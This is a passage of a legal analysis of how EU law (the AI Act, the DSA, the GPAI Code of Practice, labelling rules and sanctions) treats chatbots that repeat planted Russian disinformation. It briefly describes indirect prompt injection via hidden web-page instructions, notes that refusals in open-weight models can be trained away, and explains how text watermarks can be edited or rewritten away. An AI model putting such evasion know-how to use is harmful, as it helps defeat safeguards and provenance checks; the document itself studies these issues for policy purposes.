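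Research on opinion gives this argument some support. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's social media posts on contested topics without changing their meaning. Models from all five families tested shifted the stance of the posts. Google's Gemma 3 12B, for instance, pushed them towards the "in favour" side on every topic in one dataset except atheism. In simulations on real network data, small changes of this kind produced much larger shifts in average opinion as users influenced one another. A small error in a widely used model can therefore become a social problem.

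But the same experiment supports the opposing view. Eight of the nine models had open weights, and one, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, is far below the threshold. If models of that size also shift opinion, the risk isn't specific to frontier models. The study also measured the direction of the posts, not whether anyone changed their mind.

### The argument that it does not

A recital can help interpret an article but can't remove one of its conditions. Recital 110 lists harms that general-purpose models "could" cause, and a harm on that list must still satisfy Article 3(65) before a provider has to assess it. Recital 111 states that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The recital's point about reach also fits more naturally with the second condition, which mentions reach, than with the first.

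In their statement on the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the GPAI Code, the independent experts who chaired its drafting call specificity to frontier capabilities the core of the definition of systemic risk. They urged the Commission to say publicly that the duties apply only to risks of that kind. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 FLOP within a few years. The statement doesn't discuss disinformation, but under that limit a provider could leave repeated disinformation out of its assessment unless its model made the problem significantly worse than older models do.

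The chairs' worry is partly practical. Evaluating a model for weapons knowledge or attempts to escape control takes scarce experts, who would have too little time for this work if the list included every fault of every chatbot. That is a good reason to limit the number of providers covered, but a weaker reason to leave out a particular harm, because a company that already tests a frontier model could add questions about planted stories with fairly little extra work.

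Hacker and colleagues largely agree with the chairs about what the law now says, but disagree about what it should be. They define hallucinations as outputs that contain false or misleading information, a definition broad enough to include a planted story. They regard hallucinations as a clear candidate for systemic risk in substance, because mass exposure to plausible falsehoods wears down trust in ways that are hard to reverse. But the Act limits systemic risk to the most advanced models, and error rates fall as models improve, so the Act leaves at best "a narrow road" to recognising the risk. They therefore want legislators to remove that limit. A compute threshold could still determine who has duties, as a practical choice and not a claim about where harm comes from.

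The paper may limit this route more than necessary. On discrimination, it accepts that wider deployment and greater user trust can link a risk to advanced models, even though the evidence on whether those models are more biased is mixed. The same reasoning would help justify including false answers. However, better models seem to invent fewer facts, while the evidence on bias shows no such clear trend.

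On balance the narrower interpretation is more convincing, because the word "specific" would otherwise add almost nothing. But this interpretation creates what Hacker and colleagues call a "moving target problem". When a new generation of models arrives, last year's model may no longer be among the most advanced, and its risks would then stop being systemic in law, even if the publisher in case B keeps using it and giving readers the same false answer about Merz.

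### Why the ban on manipulative AI rarely fits

Article 5 bans some uses of AI, whatever the size of the system. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the techniques have the purpose or effect of distorting people's behaviour by seriously weakening their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

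Le Chat's answer about the plane meets almost none of the conditions. It was a mistake, not a technique, and it gave readers a false belief without steering them towards a particular decision. Even a reader who changed their vote because of it would struggle to show significant harm to a person or group. The tailored campaign comes closer, particularly if a chatbot hides who runs it and exploits a voter's fears. It would still be hard to prove that the campaign changed decisions and harmed someone as a result, and the operators are likely to be out of reach in Russia.

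The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added bans to Article 5 in July 2026. They concern sexual images of people who have not consented and child sexual abuse material, not political falsehood.

### How the DSA's idea of systemic risk differs

The DSA and the AI Act treat the plane story about Merz very differently. Hacker and colleagues point out that the DSA covers false AI answers under two of its risk categories: effects on elections, and effects on fundamental rights when the falsehood concerns a real person. The story could fall under both.

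| | DSA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which companies have the duties | Designated services, chosen by number of users | Providers of models with high-impact capabilities or an equivalent impact |
| What makes a risk systemic | An open list of categories, with no general definition | One definition with three conditions |
| Source of the risk | The design, functioning or use of the service | The capabilities of the most advanced models |
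| How the harm spreads | From user to user | From the model into the products built on it |
| False answers about a candidate | Covered | Doubtful |

The DSA's approach suits disinformation better, because how many people see a false claim usually matters more than how capable its source is. Abiri (2025) also prefers this approach, arguing in *Generative AI as Digital Media* that generative AI continues what search engines and social media began, and that risk rules aimed at measurable harms miss its influence on public debate. Kuenzler and Schmid are less satisfied with both laws, because legislators designed them without considering that language models might change people's political views.

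The DSA's weakness is that it covers few chatbots. Mistral, for instance, has to assess the risk of planted stories only if the model behind Le Chat is in the AI Act's upper tier and repeating such stories counts as a systemic risk. Otherwise, Mistral's remaining AI Act duties for the model are those in Article 53, which don't cover the accuracy of answers. The same applies to a publisher's chatbot, even when millions of people use products built on the same model.

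### Models inside designated services

A company with duties under both laws might have to assess the same risk twice. Recital 118 of the AI Act is meant to prevent this. An AI model embedded in a designated platform or search engine falls under the DSA's risk-management rules, and its provider is presumed to have met the AI Act's "corresponding obligations" unless significant systemic risks that the DSA doesn't cover emerge and are identified in the model.

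The Digital Omnibus confirms that the DSA comes first for AI systems that are part of a designated service or qualify as one themselves. Its recital 32 makes the DSA's risk assessment, mitigation and audit the "first point of entry". Officials enforcing the DSA may ask for the AI Office's opinion, and the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterwards.

The text limits the presumption in two ways. The presumption covers only corresponding obligations, and the DSA has no counterpart to some Article 55 duties, such as protecting a model against theft. It also appears in a recital, and under *Recital 114* the upper-tier duties apply whether a provider offers a model on its own or inside a product.

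Hacker and colleagues doubt that a DSA assessment will capture every risk unless the company studies the model and the service together. They want the company to examine how AI changes the platform's existing risks, how the platform changes the model's risks, and which risks arise only from the combination. A false answer that a model gives once is a minor problem, but a recommendation algorithm can show it to millions of people.

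### What this means for ChatGPT

OpenAI's recent models are almost certainly in the upper tier, since the Code's safety chairs named the company's older o3 as an example in 2025. Because ChatGPT is a designated search engine, the DSA's duties directly cover planted stories that it repeats after a search, and under recital 118 the AI Act adds little. OpenAI doesn't need to settle whether repetition is "specific" to frontier models, because the DSA has no such test.

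The presumption that OpenAI has assessed the model's risks can't help the company until it completes its first DSA assessment. ChatGPT has until January 2027 to meet the DSA's strictest duties, but Article 55 of the AI Act already applies to models that OpenAI released after August 2025.

The presumption also can't sensibly cover every use of the model. OpenAI sells the same models to developers, and the publisher in case B may use one in an undesignated chatbot. An assessment of ChatGPT's search wouldn't show how the model behaves there. An influence operation that reaches the model through a developer account doesn't use ChatGPT either. OpenAI must still assess the tailored campaign under the AI Act if the campaign satisfies the three conditions. If the publisher's chatbot merely repeats the plane story, only the weaker argument for a systemic risk is available.

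The unsettled scope of ChatGPT's designation also affects the AI Act. If OpenAI argued successfully that the DSA covers only answers that draw on a web search, the presumption would cover only those answers too, and Article 55 would apply in full to everything else the model does. A false claim that the model learned in training and repeats without searching could then fall outside the DSA, because no search took place, and outside the AI Act, because weaker models make the same mistake.

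## What does the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice ask about manipulation and false content?

Companies that sign the GPAI Code and provide the most advanced models promise to assess whether those models could help someone manipulate the public, but they make no such promise about models that repeat planted stories. They must consider false content when they list the risks a model might pose, but they can conclude that it isn't a systemic risk and assess it no further. No signatory may leave out manipulation, yet the published company frameworks cover it in little detail. OpenAI's framework defines no risk levels for it, and Google DeepMind calls its own threshold exploratory.

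### A voluntary code with legal weight

According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Code is a voluntary tool with three chapters. The transparency and copyright chapters help all model providers show that they meet Article 53 of the AI Act. The Safety and Security chapter is only for providers of models with systemic risk, who must also meet Article 55. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for showing compliance. Signatories can rely on it instead of devising their own proof.

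That protection is useful but incomplete. The safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A company that declines to sign breaks no law, because it can satisfy Article 55 in other ways. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines.

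Independent experts wrote the safety chapter over nine months, while providers and civil society commented on successive drafts. In the third draft, the experts mainly streamlined and clarified the text and added detail, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

### Who has signed

In September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies as signatories of the whole Code, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. It listed xAI, which develops Grok, only for the Safety and Security chapter. Kroet (2025) reported 26 signatories when the Commission published its first list in August 2025.

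xAI signed only the Code's Safety and Security chapter, but that chapter contains all the commitments on manipulation. It has to show by other means that it complies with the AI Act's transparency and copyright obligations.

Meta refused to sign the Code in 2025 and was still missing from the list of signatories in September 2026, as were the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu. All four have released open-weight models, the kind that the small firm in case C adapts. Article 55 still applies to any of them whose models carry systemic risk, but they haven't promised to assess manipulation the way the Code prescribes.

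### The process, applied to a propaganda campaign

Suppose a signatory is preparing to release a new model and considers the tailored propaganda campaign about Merz's plane described earlier. The chapter published by the European Commission sets out seven steps for the company.

The Code starts with the Safety and Security Framework, a document in which the company explains how it assesses risks and what it will do when a model reaches a given level of danger. The company must finalise the framework at least two weeks before the model goes on the market and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. It reviews the framework at least once a year.

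The company then identifies the model's systemic risks under Measure 2.1. Part of this is open-ended, because the company compiles its own list of possible risks and decides which of them are systemic. It must then add four "specified" risks, whatever it thinks of them:

- helping people to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyberattacks
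- harmful manipulation

For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm could happen. The tailored campaign would be an obvious scenario for harmful manipulation.

The third step is analysis. The company gathers outside evidence, and one suggested method is to review training data for signs of tampering. It might look there for mass-produced articles from the Pravda network. It also tests the model. In a "human uplift" study, for example, the company might compare an influence campaign that one team planned with the model's help to one that another team planned without it. The company then has to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be.

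After release, a signatory that builds its own products on its model must keep monitoring the model inside them, so OpenAI should be monitoring its models in ChatGPT. The chapter has no equally specific requirement for products that other companies build, such as the publisher's chatbot in case B. Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to their models, and must not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules. In most cases, signatories can delay publication of the findings by no more than 30 business days. An organisation like GDI could apply for this access, although the company sets the selection criteria and the access is for studying systemic risks.

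Next, the company decides whether the risk is acceptable. Under Measure 4.1 it defines "systemic risk tiers", levels of danger based on what the model can do. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a level that the model hasn't reached. The company must use tiers for the four specified risks, but for a risk that it identified itself, it may use other criteria if tiers aren't suitable. It must also leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is unacceptable, the company can't release the model until it has reduced the risk.

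Providers can reduce a risk by, for example, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its outputs, or limiting access to vetted customers at first. These measures have to withstand attempts to get around them and suit the way the provider distributes the model. Those requirements are hard to meet for an open-weight model, because people who download it can train the refusals away and run it where the provider can't see them.

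The company records all this in a Model Report and gives it to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must justify the decision to release the model and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company publishes only a summary, and only if that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. It must update the report when something undermines the report's reasoning, such as giving the model new tools, so a company that adds live web search should check whether its assessment still holds.

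Finally, the company reports serious incidents. It does so within two days if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and within 15 days if the model contributed to serious harm to health or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. An influence campaign will seldom fit these categories, so a model could contribute to such a campaign without triggering a report.

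### Why a repeated story is a poor fit for "harmful manipulation"

Appendix 1.4 defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model will help someone bring about the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The means are persuasion, deception and messages tailored to the individual, and the victims are either the public at large or the people who take high-stakes decisions. The appendix emphasises long conversations and influence that people can't reasonably detect, and lists damage to democratic processes as a possible result.

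A tailored campaign fits almost every phrase of the Code's description of manipulation. In such a campaign, someone with a strategy and a large audience uses the model to adapt the message to each reader and keep the conversation going.

Le Chat's answer about the plane is different. The strategy was Storm-1516's, not Mistral's or the reader's. The answer wasn't personalised and didn't take a long conversation to produce.

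It could arguably be included anyway. The chapter's glossary defines deception as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", which doesn't require intent. A chatbot that regularly confirms planted stories systematically produces false beliefs. Storm-1516 targets large populations, and a chatbot that relies on unknown websites helps it reach them. Readers can't easily detect the influence, since they see a confidently worded answer and not the operation behind it.

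This reading is hard to square with the text. The appendix is about models that significantly enhance someone's ability to persuade, deceive or target people, and a chatbot that summarises a web page does more to spread the content than to improve anyone's ability to do those things. In cases of doubt, the chapter also refers readers to the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which repeated stories probably don't meet. A provider could reasonably leave the plane story out of its manipulation assessment.

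### False content on the open list

Repeated disinformation is more likely to be covered where signatories compile their own lists of risks. Appendix 1.1 names five broad types of risk, such as risks to public security and to society as a whole, and gives examples that signatories must draw on. The examples include risks to democratic processes and risks from "illegal, violent, hateful, radicalising, or false content".

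Appendix 1.3 lists features of a model that can give rise to systemic risk. One is a "tendency to 'hallucinate', to produce misinformation, or to obscure sources of information". Others are access to tools and the number of people who use products built on the model. A popular chatbot that searches the web, finds EUInfo and presents its story without warning readers about the source nearly fits this description.

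The company still has to judge whether the risk is systemic. It applies the three conditions in the AI Act's definition, which the chapter calls essential, and considers six other characteristics that can support a finding that it is.

| Contributing characteristic | Does it describe planted stories that a chatbot repeats? |
|---|---|
| The risk grows with the model's capabilities | Doubtful, since a better model may repeat fewer of them |
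| It grows with the model's reach | Yes |
| It can materialise quickly | Yes, Le Chat was repeating the plane story within weeks of its publication |
| It can set off other risks | Possibly, for instance if voters stop trusting an election |
| It is hard to reverse | Partly. A company can change its search filters quickly, but a claim learned in training stays until it retrains the model |
| A few actors can cause outsized effects | Yes, one disposable website was enough |

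Planted stories fit these characteristics well, but that can't make up for failing an essential condition. A provider could still include them by relying on the chapter's precautionary principle, which applies when scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. It can also exclude them by relying on the expert chairs' narrow reading of the Act.

Most providers have good reason to exclude systemic risks beyond the four that the Code makes compulsory, because each additional risk brings more tests and another possible obstacle to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 as the public summary of its framework under the Code, lists only the compulsory four, which don't include false content.

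A company that excludes false content must still describe in its Model Report how it identified risks of the types in Appendix 1.1, so the AI Office can see whether it considered the subject seriously. Signatories must also consider relevant information that the AI Office sends them. If the AI Office sent them Greene and Shapiro's results along with GDI's, they would have to consider both, but they could still exclude false content.

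Suppose a provider did treat planted stories as a systemic risk. Since this isn't one of the four specified risks, the provider could set a limit on the error rate instead of defining capability tiers. It might require that a model state planted claims as true in no more than 10% of answers on data voids. If the model failed on 16 of 200 test questions, the measured rate would be 8%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 13%, leaving no safety margin. With 10 failures, the interval would be about 3% to 9%, and the provider could release the model with more confidence.

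Some existing tests are related to this problem but don't measure it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document to make the model do something its user didn't ask for. The model's rate of resisting these attacks rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. But a planted story can mislead a model with a false claim alone, so a model could ignore every hidden command on EUInfo and still treat the article as true.

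### Google DeepMind's threshold

Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own safety framework in September 2025. The framework uses "critical capability levels", the points at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without extra safeguards. According to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), the new level covers models with powerful manipulative abilities that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour "systematically and substantially" in high-stakes situations.

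The current version, 3.1, dates from 17 April 2026 and keeps this level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the update, notes that the framework classes manipulation as a misuse risk, alongside cyberattacks and weapons. This covers the tailored campaign, where the user is a propagandist, but not the plane story, because asking Le Chat whether Merz had bought a Boeing is not misuse.

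In March 2026, Google DeepMind (2026) described a way of measuring manipulation with human participants. Researchers recorded each person's attitude to a topic, then randomly assigned people to one of three groups: one without AI, one with a model that was not explicitly instructed to steer them, and one with a model that was. Afterwards they measured attitudes again and tested whether behaviour had changed. The method measures how successful a model's manipulation attempts are (efficacy) separately from how often it makes them (propensity). Google DeepMind describes its threshold for harmful manipulation as exploratory.

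The Code requires this kind of evidence because its tiers must be measurable. The study also rightly measures the effect on people, which none of the audits of chatbot answers did. Its weakness for this subject is that it covers only models that try to persuade someone. A model that wrongly confirms a story may change what the reader believes without trying to persuade them.

### OpenAI's missing tiers

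OpenAI, by contrast, has stopped tracking persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its internal process for managing severe risks. An early version tracked persuasion as one of four main categories, but *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) removed it. The framework now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. OpenAI deals with persuasion through rules for how its models behave, limits on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

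According to the announcement, the risks OpenAI tracks should be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Persuasion fits the last criterion poorly because public opinion usually shifts slowly and can shift back. But a false story published a day before an election could do damage that no correction would undo.

Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. One critic told Fortune (2025) that the decision was a mistake, given how persuasive language models were becoming. An anonymous AI safety researcher found it reasonable to handle such misuse through OpenAI's terms of service, because persuasion is hard to test before release and vaguer than help with a chemical weapon. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical review,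 objected that persuasion wasn't even among the categories for further research.

OpenAI has signed the Code, and its Frontier Governance Framework covers harmful manipulation. Unlike the Code, the framework explicitly names influence operations and election interference in its definition. It sets out three tiers with examples for cyberattacks and for weapons, but none for manipulation. It describes OpenAI's approach to manipulation as exploratory and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand.

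This is hard to reconcile with the Code OpenAI signed, which requires signatories to define measurable tiers for manipulation and to estimate the probability and severity of harm. OpenAI writes that it currently makes such estimates for the other three risks. The Code's process also includes monitoring after release, but this does not replace testing. The AI Office receives the full framework, which may contain more than the public summary. However, OpenAI describes its approach as being in the early stages, so the unpublished material is unlikely to include a finished set of tiers.

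OpenAI could defend its approach as an alternative method, which the chapter's recitals encourage only where a provider can demonstrate that the method is at least as safe and more efficient. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), which OpenAI published two days before the AI Office gained its enforcement powers, presents the company's two frameworks as the way it turns the Code into practical decisions, and gives cybersecurity as its detailed example.

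Anthropic, Mistral and xAI have signed the same chapter. Any of their models that carry systemic risk therefore need measurable manipulation tiers too.

### Can a company test for persuasion before release?

Persuasion is harder to test in practice than the ability to design cyberattacks. A company can run a model on a test network to find out whether it can design a cyberattack, but finding out whether it persuades people requires human participants, and most effects on opinion are small.

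A hypothetical study measures changes in attitude on a 100-point scale after one group reads a leaflet and another talks to the model. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 20 points, the company would need about 1,570 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that the model moves people two points further than the leaflet, at the usual 5% significance level. It would need only about 250 in each to detect a five-point difference. These numbers are feasible for a large company, but the cost grows if it wants separate results for several topics and for all 24 official EU languages.

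Companies wouldn't have to repeat everything for each release, since the Code lets them reuse an earlier assessment that is still appropriate. They could run one large study and repeat it when a model became markedly more capable. The difficulty therefore justifies coarse tiers, wide safety margins and perhaps some delay while researchers agree on methods, but not having no tiers at all. Google DeepMind's work suggests that a company can at least start measuring.

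Testing before release also covers cases that monitoring can't. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* describes a June 2026 threat report in which OpenAI said it had banned a cluster of accounts. OpenAI said people based in China had used ChatGPT to stir up feeling against data centres and tariffs in the United States, with very little effect. The case is evidence that monitoring catches some operations, but it can't show how many OpenAI missed. The company also has a commercial interest in how the public views data centres.

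A company also cannot ban someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers. The assessment before release is the developer's last chance to act on such a model, so OpenAI's preference for later monitoring makes sense only for models that companies host themselves.

The signatories and the AI Office can settle what a manipulation tier should look like in a task force of signatories, which the AI Office chairs. *AI model developers see EU launch task force for code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the task force first met at the end of January 2026. Its members include OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, and its work includes guidance and research. A shared test for persuasion would spare each company from developing its own and let the AI Office compare results across models.

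## Do the AI Act's labelling rules help against repeated propaganda?

The labelling rules in Article 50 of the AI Act hardly help when a chatbot repeats a planted story. The reader learns from the label that a machine wrote the answer, but not that the claim came from a propaganda site. The rules help more when an influence operation publishes AI-written articles and synthetic video. Covert operators won't label their own work, so most of the benefit depends on labelling by the companies whose tools they use.

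### Who has to label what

Article 50 gives some duties to the provider of an AI system and others to its deployer.

| Duty | Who owes it | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | Provider | The fact is obvious |
| Mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text so that software can detect it | Provider | Standard editing, or changes that leave the meaning intact |
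| Disclose that a deepfake is AI-made | Deployer | Lighter disclosure for evident satire, art or fiction |
| Disclose that a published text on a matter of public interest is AI-made | Deployer | Human review, with someone holding editorial responsibility |

A further duty, for systems that read emotions or sort people by biometric features, has no bearing on disinformation.

Under the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a chatbot normally needs one clear notice at the start of a conversation, and a line in the terms of service isn't enough. The exception for cases where it's obvious that the user is dealing with an AI doesn't cover chatbots open to the general public, because children and people with little experience of AI may use them. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings. Its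 examples include financial, legal and health advice, but not news or elections.

The second kind of label is a signal that software can recognise but readers don't see. The provider must embed it and make a way of detecting it available. AI-written summaries need this mark, so Le Chat's answer about Merz's plane would need one. The Commission treats AI translation as a minor alteration that needs no mark, so any machine translations the Pravda network uses would be exempt.

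A video of something that doesn't exist but plausibly could, such as a converted Boeing, would count as a deepfake whether or not its maker meant to deceive anyone. Private individuals don't have to label their deepfakes, even on social media, so the labelling duty doesn't cover a sympathiser who makes propaganda videos unpaid.

Article 50 covers systems, not models, so the company that supplies the publisher's model in case B has no duties under it. The publisher must mark its chatbot's answers, but it can rely on marking that the supplier built into the model. The small firm in case C has the same duty, even though its model has an open licence.

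### What applies since August 2026

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, except that providers of generative systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking. The Digital Omnibus introduced this delay in a new Article 111(4), and it applied to Le Chat and ChatGPT. The chatbot notice and the deployers' labels were not delayed.

The duties don't apply to material published before August 2026, so nobody has to label EUInfo's March 2026 article or the video on X. A text on a matter of public interest does need a label if someone generated it before August but published it afterwards.

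### The plane story with a label on it

If a reader asks Le Chat about the plane today and gets the same wrong answer, Mistral has met its labelling duties as long as Le Chat discloses that it is an AI and the answer is marked as AI-generated. Most readers already know they are using an AI, and the mark records only how the text was produced, so the reader still believes that Merz bought the plane.

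The fourth duty covers only published text, so it doesn't apply to the answer. The Commission's examples of text outside the duty include a news summary that a chatbot writes for the one user who asked. A newspaper that posted the same summary on its website would have to label it or have an editor check it. The difference makes sense because someone who asks a chatbot knows what wrote the answer, while a newspaper reader may not. But a chatbot can give the same false answer privately to thousands of people.

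The assistant in case D is harder to classify. If it replies under a public post, anyone on the network can read the answer, so the network could arguably be publishing AI-written text on a matter of public interest.

The AI Act can require a label on AI-generated text whether or not the text is true. A weather service must label an accurate storm warning it generates with AI, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility, but a false article that RT's staff wrote themselves needs no label.

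That exception is the only part of Article 50 that comes close to requiring accuracy. The reviewer must know the subject and check the substance of the text, including its facts. A spell-check isn't enough, and the exception no longer applies if an AI tool makes substantive changes after the editor has signed off. A person or organisation must also take legal responsibility for the text, and the Commission wants their identity and contact details to be public. A disposable site that hides its owners can't meet that condition. A propaganda outlet with an office and an editor could try, and an authority would then have to judge whether its fact-checking was genuine. If the outlet didn't qualify, it would only have to label the text.

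### AI-written articles and synthetic video

Article 50 applies to influence operations based outside the EU. A foreign deployer has to label its content if it foresees that people in the EU will see it, and posting a deepfake on the open internet is enough to meet that condition. If Storm-1516 invented another story about Merz, its operators would have to label any synthetic video and any AI-written article that nobody had properly reviewed.

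Propaganda operators will not comply with the labelling rules, because a label would spoil the deception. They are also anonymous and probably out of the EU's reach, so the threat of a fine means little to them. The deployers' duties mostly affect organisations that were not trying to deceive anyone, such as newspapers and advertising agencies. This could help the operators a little, because if reputable publishers label their synthetic images, readers may come to treat a missing label as a sign that an image is real.

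The marking duty is more promising because it doesn't depend on the operator's honesty. If the operator makes a video with a commercial generator, the company behind the generator has to embed the mark. Some operations use mainstream tools, including the one behind the China-based accounts that OpenAI banned in 2026.

### The Transparency Code

The Transparency Code sets out how companies can do the marking. Independent experts wrote it, the Commission published it on 10 June 2026, and both the Commission and the AI Board have assessed it as adequate. One section is for providers and the other for deployers. It relies on two main techniques:

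- **Signed metadata.** The file contains a statement that AI made or altered it, with a digital signature and a time stamp that reveal tampering. The Code names no product, but IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that only C2PA, an industry standard for recording a file's origin, meets the criteria.
- **Imperceptible watermarks.** The generator makes tiny changes to the pixels, the sound or the choice of words, which people don't notice but a detector can find.

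Providers may also keep fingerprints or logs of what their systems produce, so that they can compare a suspicious file with their records.

The law firm Bristows says no single technique meets all the Act's requirements, so signatories have to combine several. Free-form text is an exception. According to another law firm, Freshfields, the Code requires watermarks on it only when it is longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. A chatbot could confirm the plane story in half that length, and a typical social media post is shorter still.

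According to the European Commission (2026), the list of signatories had grown from more than 180 to 266 by 18 November, with 103 signing the section for providers and 219 the section for deployers. The providers include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, as well as Meta, which refused to sign the GPAI Code. xAI and DeepSeek are not among them. The deployers include Lufthansa, many small agencies and consultancies, and several Lithuanian and Greek news sites.

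The Commission suggests that non-signatories compare their own measures with the Code's, and warns that they may receive more requests for information. But the recitals of the Digital Omnibus make clear that signing doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance.

### How many generators mark their output, and do the marks last?

Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, tested 50 widely used AI image generators and found adequate machine-readable marking in 38% of them and adequate deepfake labelling in 8%. The study predates the duties, so its results are a baseline rather than a measure of compliance. The 8% figure also reflects a strict test, because the researchers looked for a visible label in the image itself, whereas the law makes the deployer responsible for labelling a deepfake and lets it choose the method.

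Companies have mixed incentives to label AI images. Many customers want images with no trace of AI, and providers want to please them. But developers also have a reason to recognise synthetic images, because models get worse when they are trained on AI-generated content.

Rijsbosch and colleagues note that people can remove metadata and that social networks often strip it automatically when someone uploads a file. A digital signature reveals that someone has altered the metadata, but it doesn't work once all the metadata is gone. Watermarks are more durable because they are part of the content, especially if the generator embeds them in an image's frequencies rather than directly in its pixels.

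Text is the hardest type of content to mark. Copying a paragraph into a new web page strips its metadata, leaving only the watermark. In a simplified version of one common method, a secret key splits the vocabulary in half before each token, and the model slightly favours one half. Ordinary text takes about 50% of its tokens from the favoured half, while watermarked text might take, say, 60%.

| Text | Favoured tokens | Chance that ordinary text scores as high |
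|---|---|---|
| 200 tokens, unedited | 120 | About 0.3% |
| 50 tokens, unedited | 30 | About 10% |
| 200 tokens, half of them rewritten by a person | 110 | About 9% |

A detector that accepted the second or third result as proof would wrongly flag roughly one in ten human-written texts of the same length. This helps explain why the Code exempts short texts. It also means that a patient operator can edit a watermark away, or remove nearly all of the signal by having a model without a watermark rewrite the article.

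An operator can also avoid marks by running an open-weight generator on its own computers and leaving out the marking step. Marking will therefore catch careless or hurried operators more often than well-organised ones. It may still be useful, because operations that publish quickly and cheaply have little time to edit each item.

### Platforms and search engines as checkers

Marking synthetic content helps only if someone checks for the marks. Recitals 120 and 136 of the AI Act link the marking and labelling duties to designated services' duty under the DSA to reduce systemic risks. The idea is that AI companies make synthetic content detectable and large platforms then detect it.

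The DSA's list of possible measures includes prominent markings on realistic fake images, audio and video (Article 35(1)(k)). This goes further than Article 50 because it covers fakes made with any tool and concerns the service that spreads them, whoever made them. X could therefore scan uploaded videos for watermarks and add its own label to a new video about Merz's plane, even though the operator had not labelled it.

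The AI Act doesn't require X to preserve marks on AI content or help users identify it. A platform that only spreads other people's content isn't a deployer, and the European Commission merely encourages platforms to take these steps. If X stripped the metadata from a video on upload, it would not breach Article 50, but it might breach the DSA, depending on whether its measures as a whole were reasonable. Labels also don't affect whether content is legal, so X would still have to handle a notice about a labelled defamatory deepfake in the usual way.

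The same link will matter for ChatGPT from January 2027. Before ChatGPT uses a page or video in an answer, OpenAI could check it for marks, which might expose some synthetic footage. Checking would do less against planted articles, because their watermarks are easy to remove and many honest publishers use AI too.

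## Do the EU sanctions on Russian state media bind chatbots?

The sanctions probably bind chatbots, at least when a chatbot links to a banned outlet or reproduces its articles, though no EU court has yet ruled on this. They apply to companies of any size and can make a single answer unlawful, whereas the DSA and the AI Act don't make an answer unlawful for containing an ordinary falsehood. But the ban depends on the source, so a chatbot that reproduces an RT article may break it, while one that repeats EUInfo's story about Merz's plane does not.

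### The broadcasting ban

The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2022/350* (2022) added the ban as Article 2f of an older sanctions law, Regulation 833/2014. Article 2f forbids "operators" to broadcast any content by the outlets named in an annex, or to "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute" to broadcasting it. The ban applies to any means of transmission, and the article lists cable, satellite, internet providers, video-sharing platforms and apps as examples.

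By July 2024 the annex listed RT and Sputnik with their subsidiaries, television channels such as Rossiya 1 and Pervyi Kanal, the news agency RIA Novosti, the newspaper Izvestia and several smaller outlets, according to Science Feedback (2024), a fact-checking organisation. The ban on eight further outlets dates from 9 April 2025, according to *EU restrictive measures in response to situation in Ukraine* by Coimisiún na Meán, the Irish media regulator.

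RT's French arm challenged the ban, and the EU's General Court upheld it in *RT France v Council* in July 2022. The court accepted that the ban restricts freedom of expression, but found it justified because it was temporary, protected public order and security, and put pressure on Russia to end the war. It also found that milder measures, such as banning only certain content or requiring a warning, would not have worked as well. The case was about a broadcaster's right to keep broadcasting, so it doesn't settle what a chatbot may quote, but it suggests that a provider can't make an RT article acceptable just by adding a warning.

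### Asset freezes, and the company behind the Pravda network

A separate set of sanctions targets people and bodies behind Russian influence operations. *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* requires EU businesses to freeze the assets of anyone on its list and bars them from making money or "economic resources" available to those listed, even indirectly.

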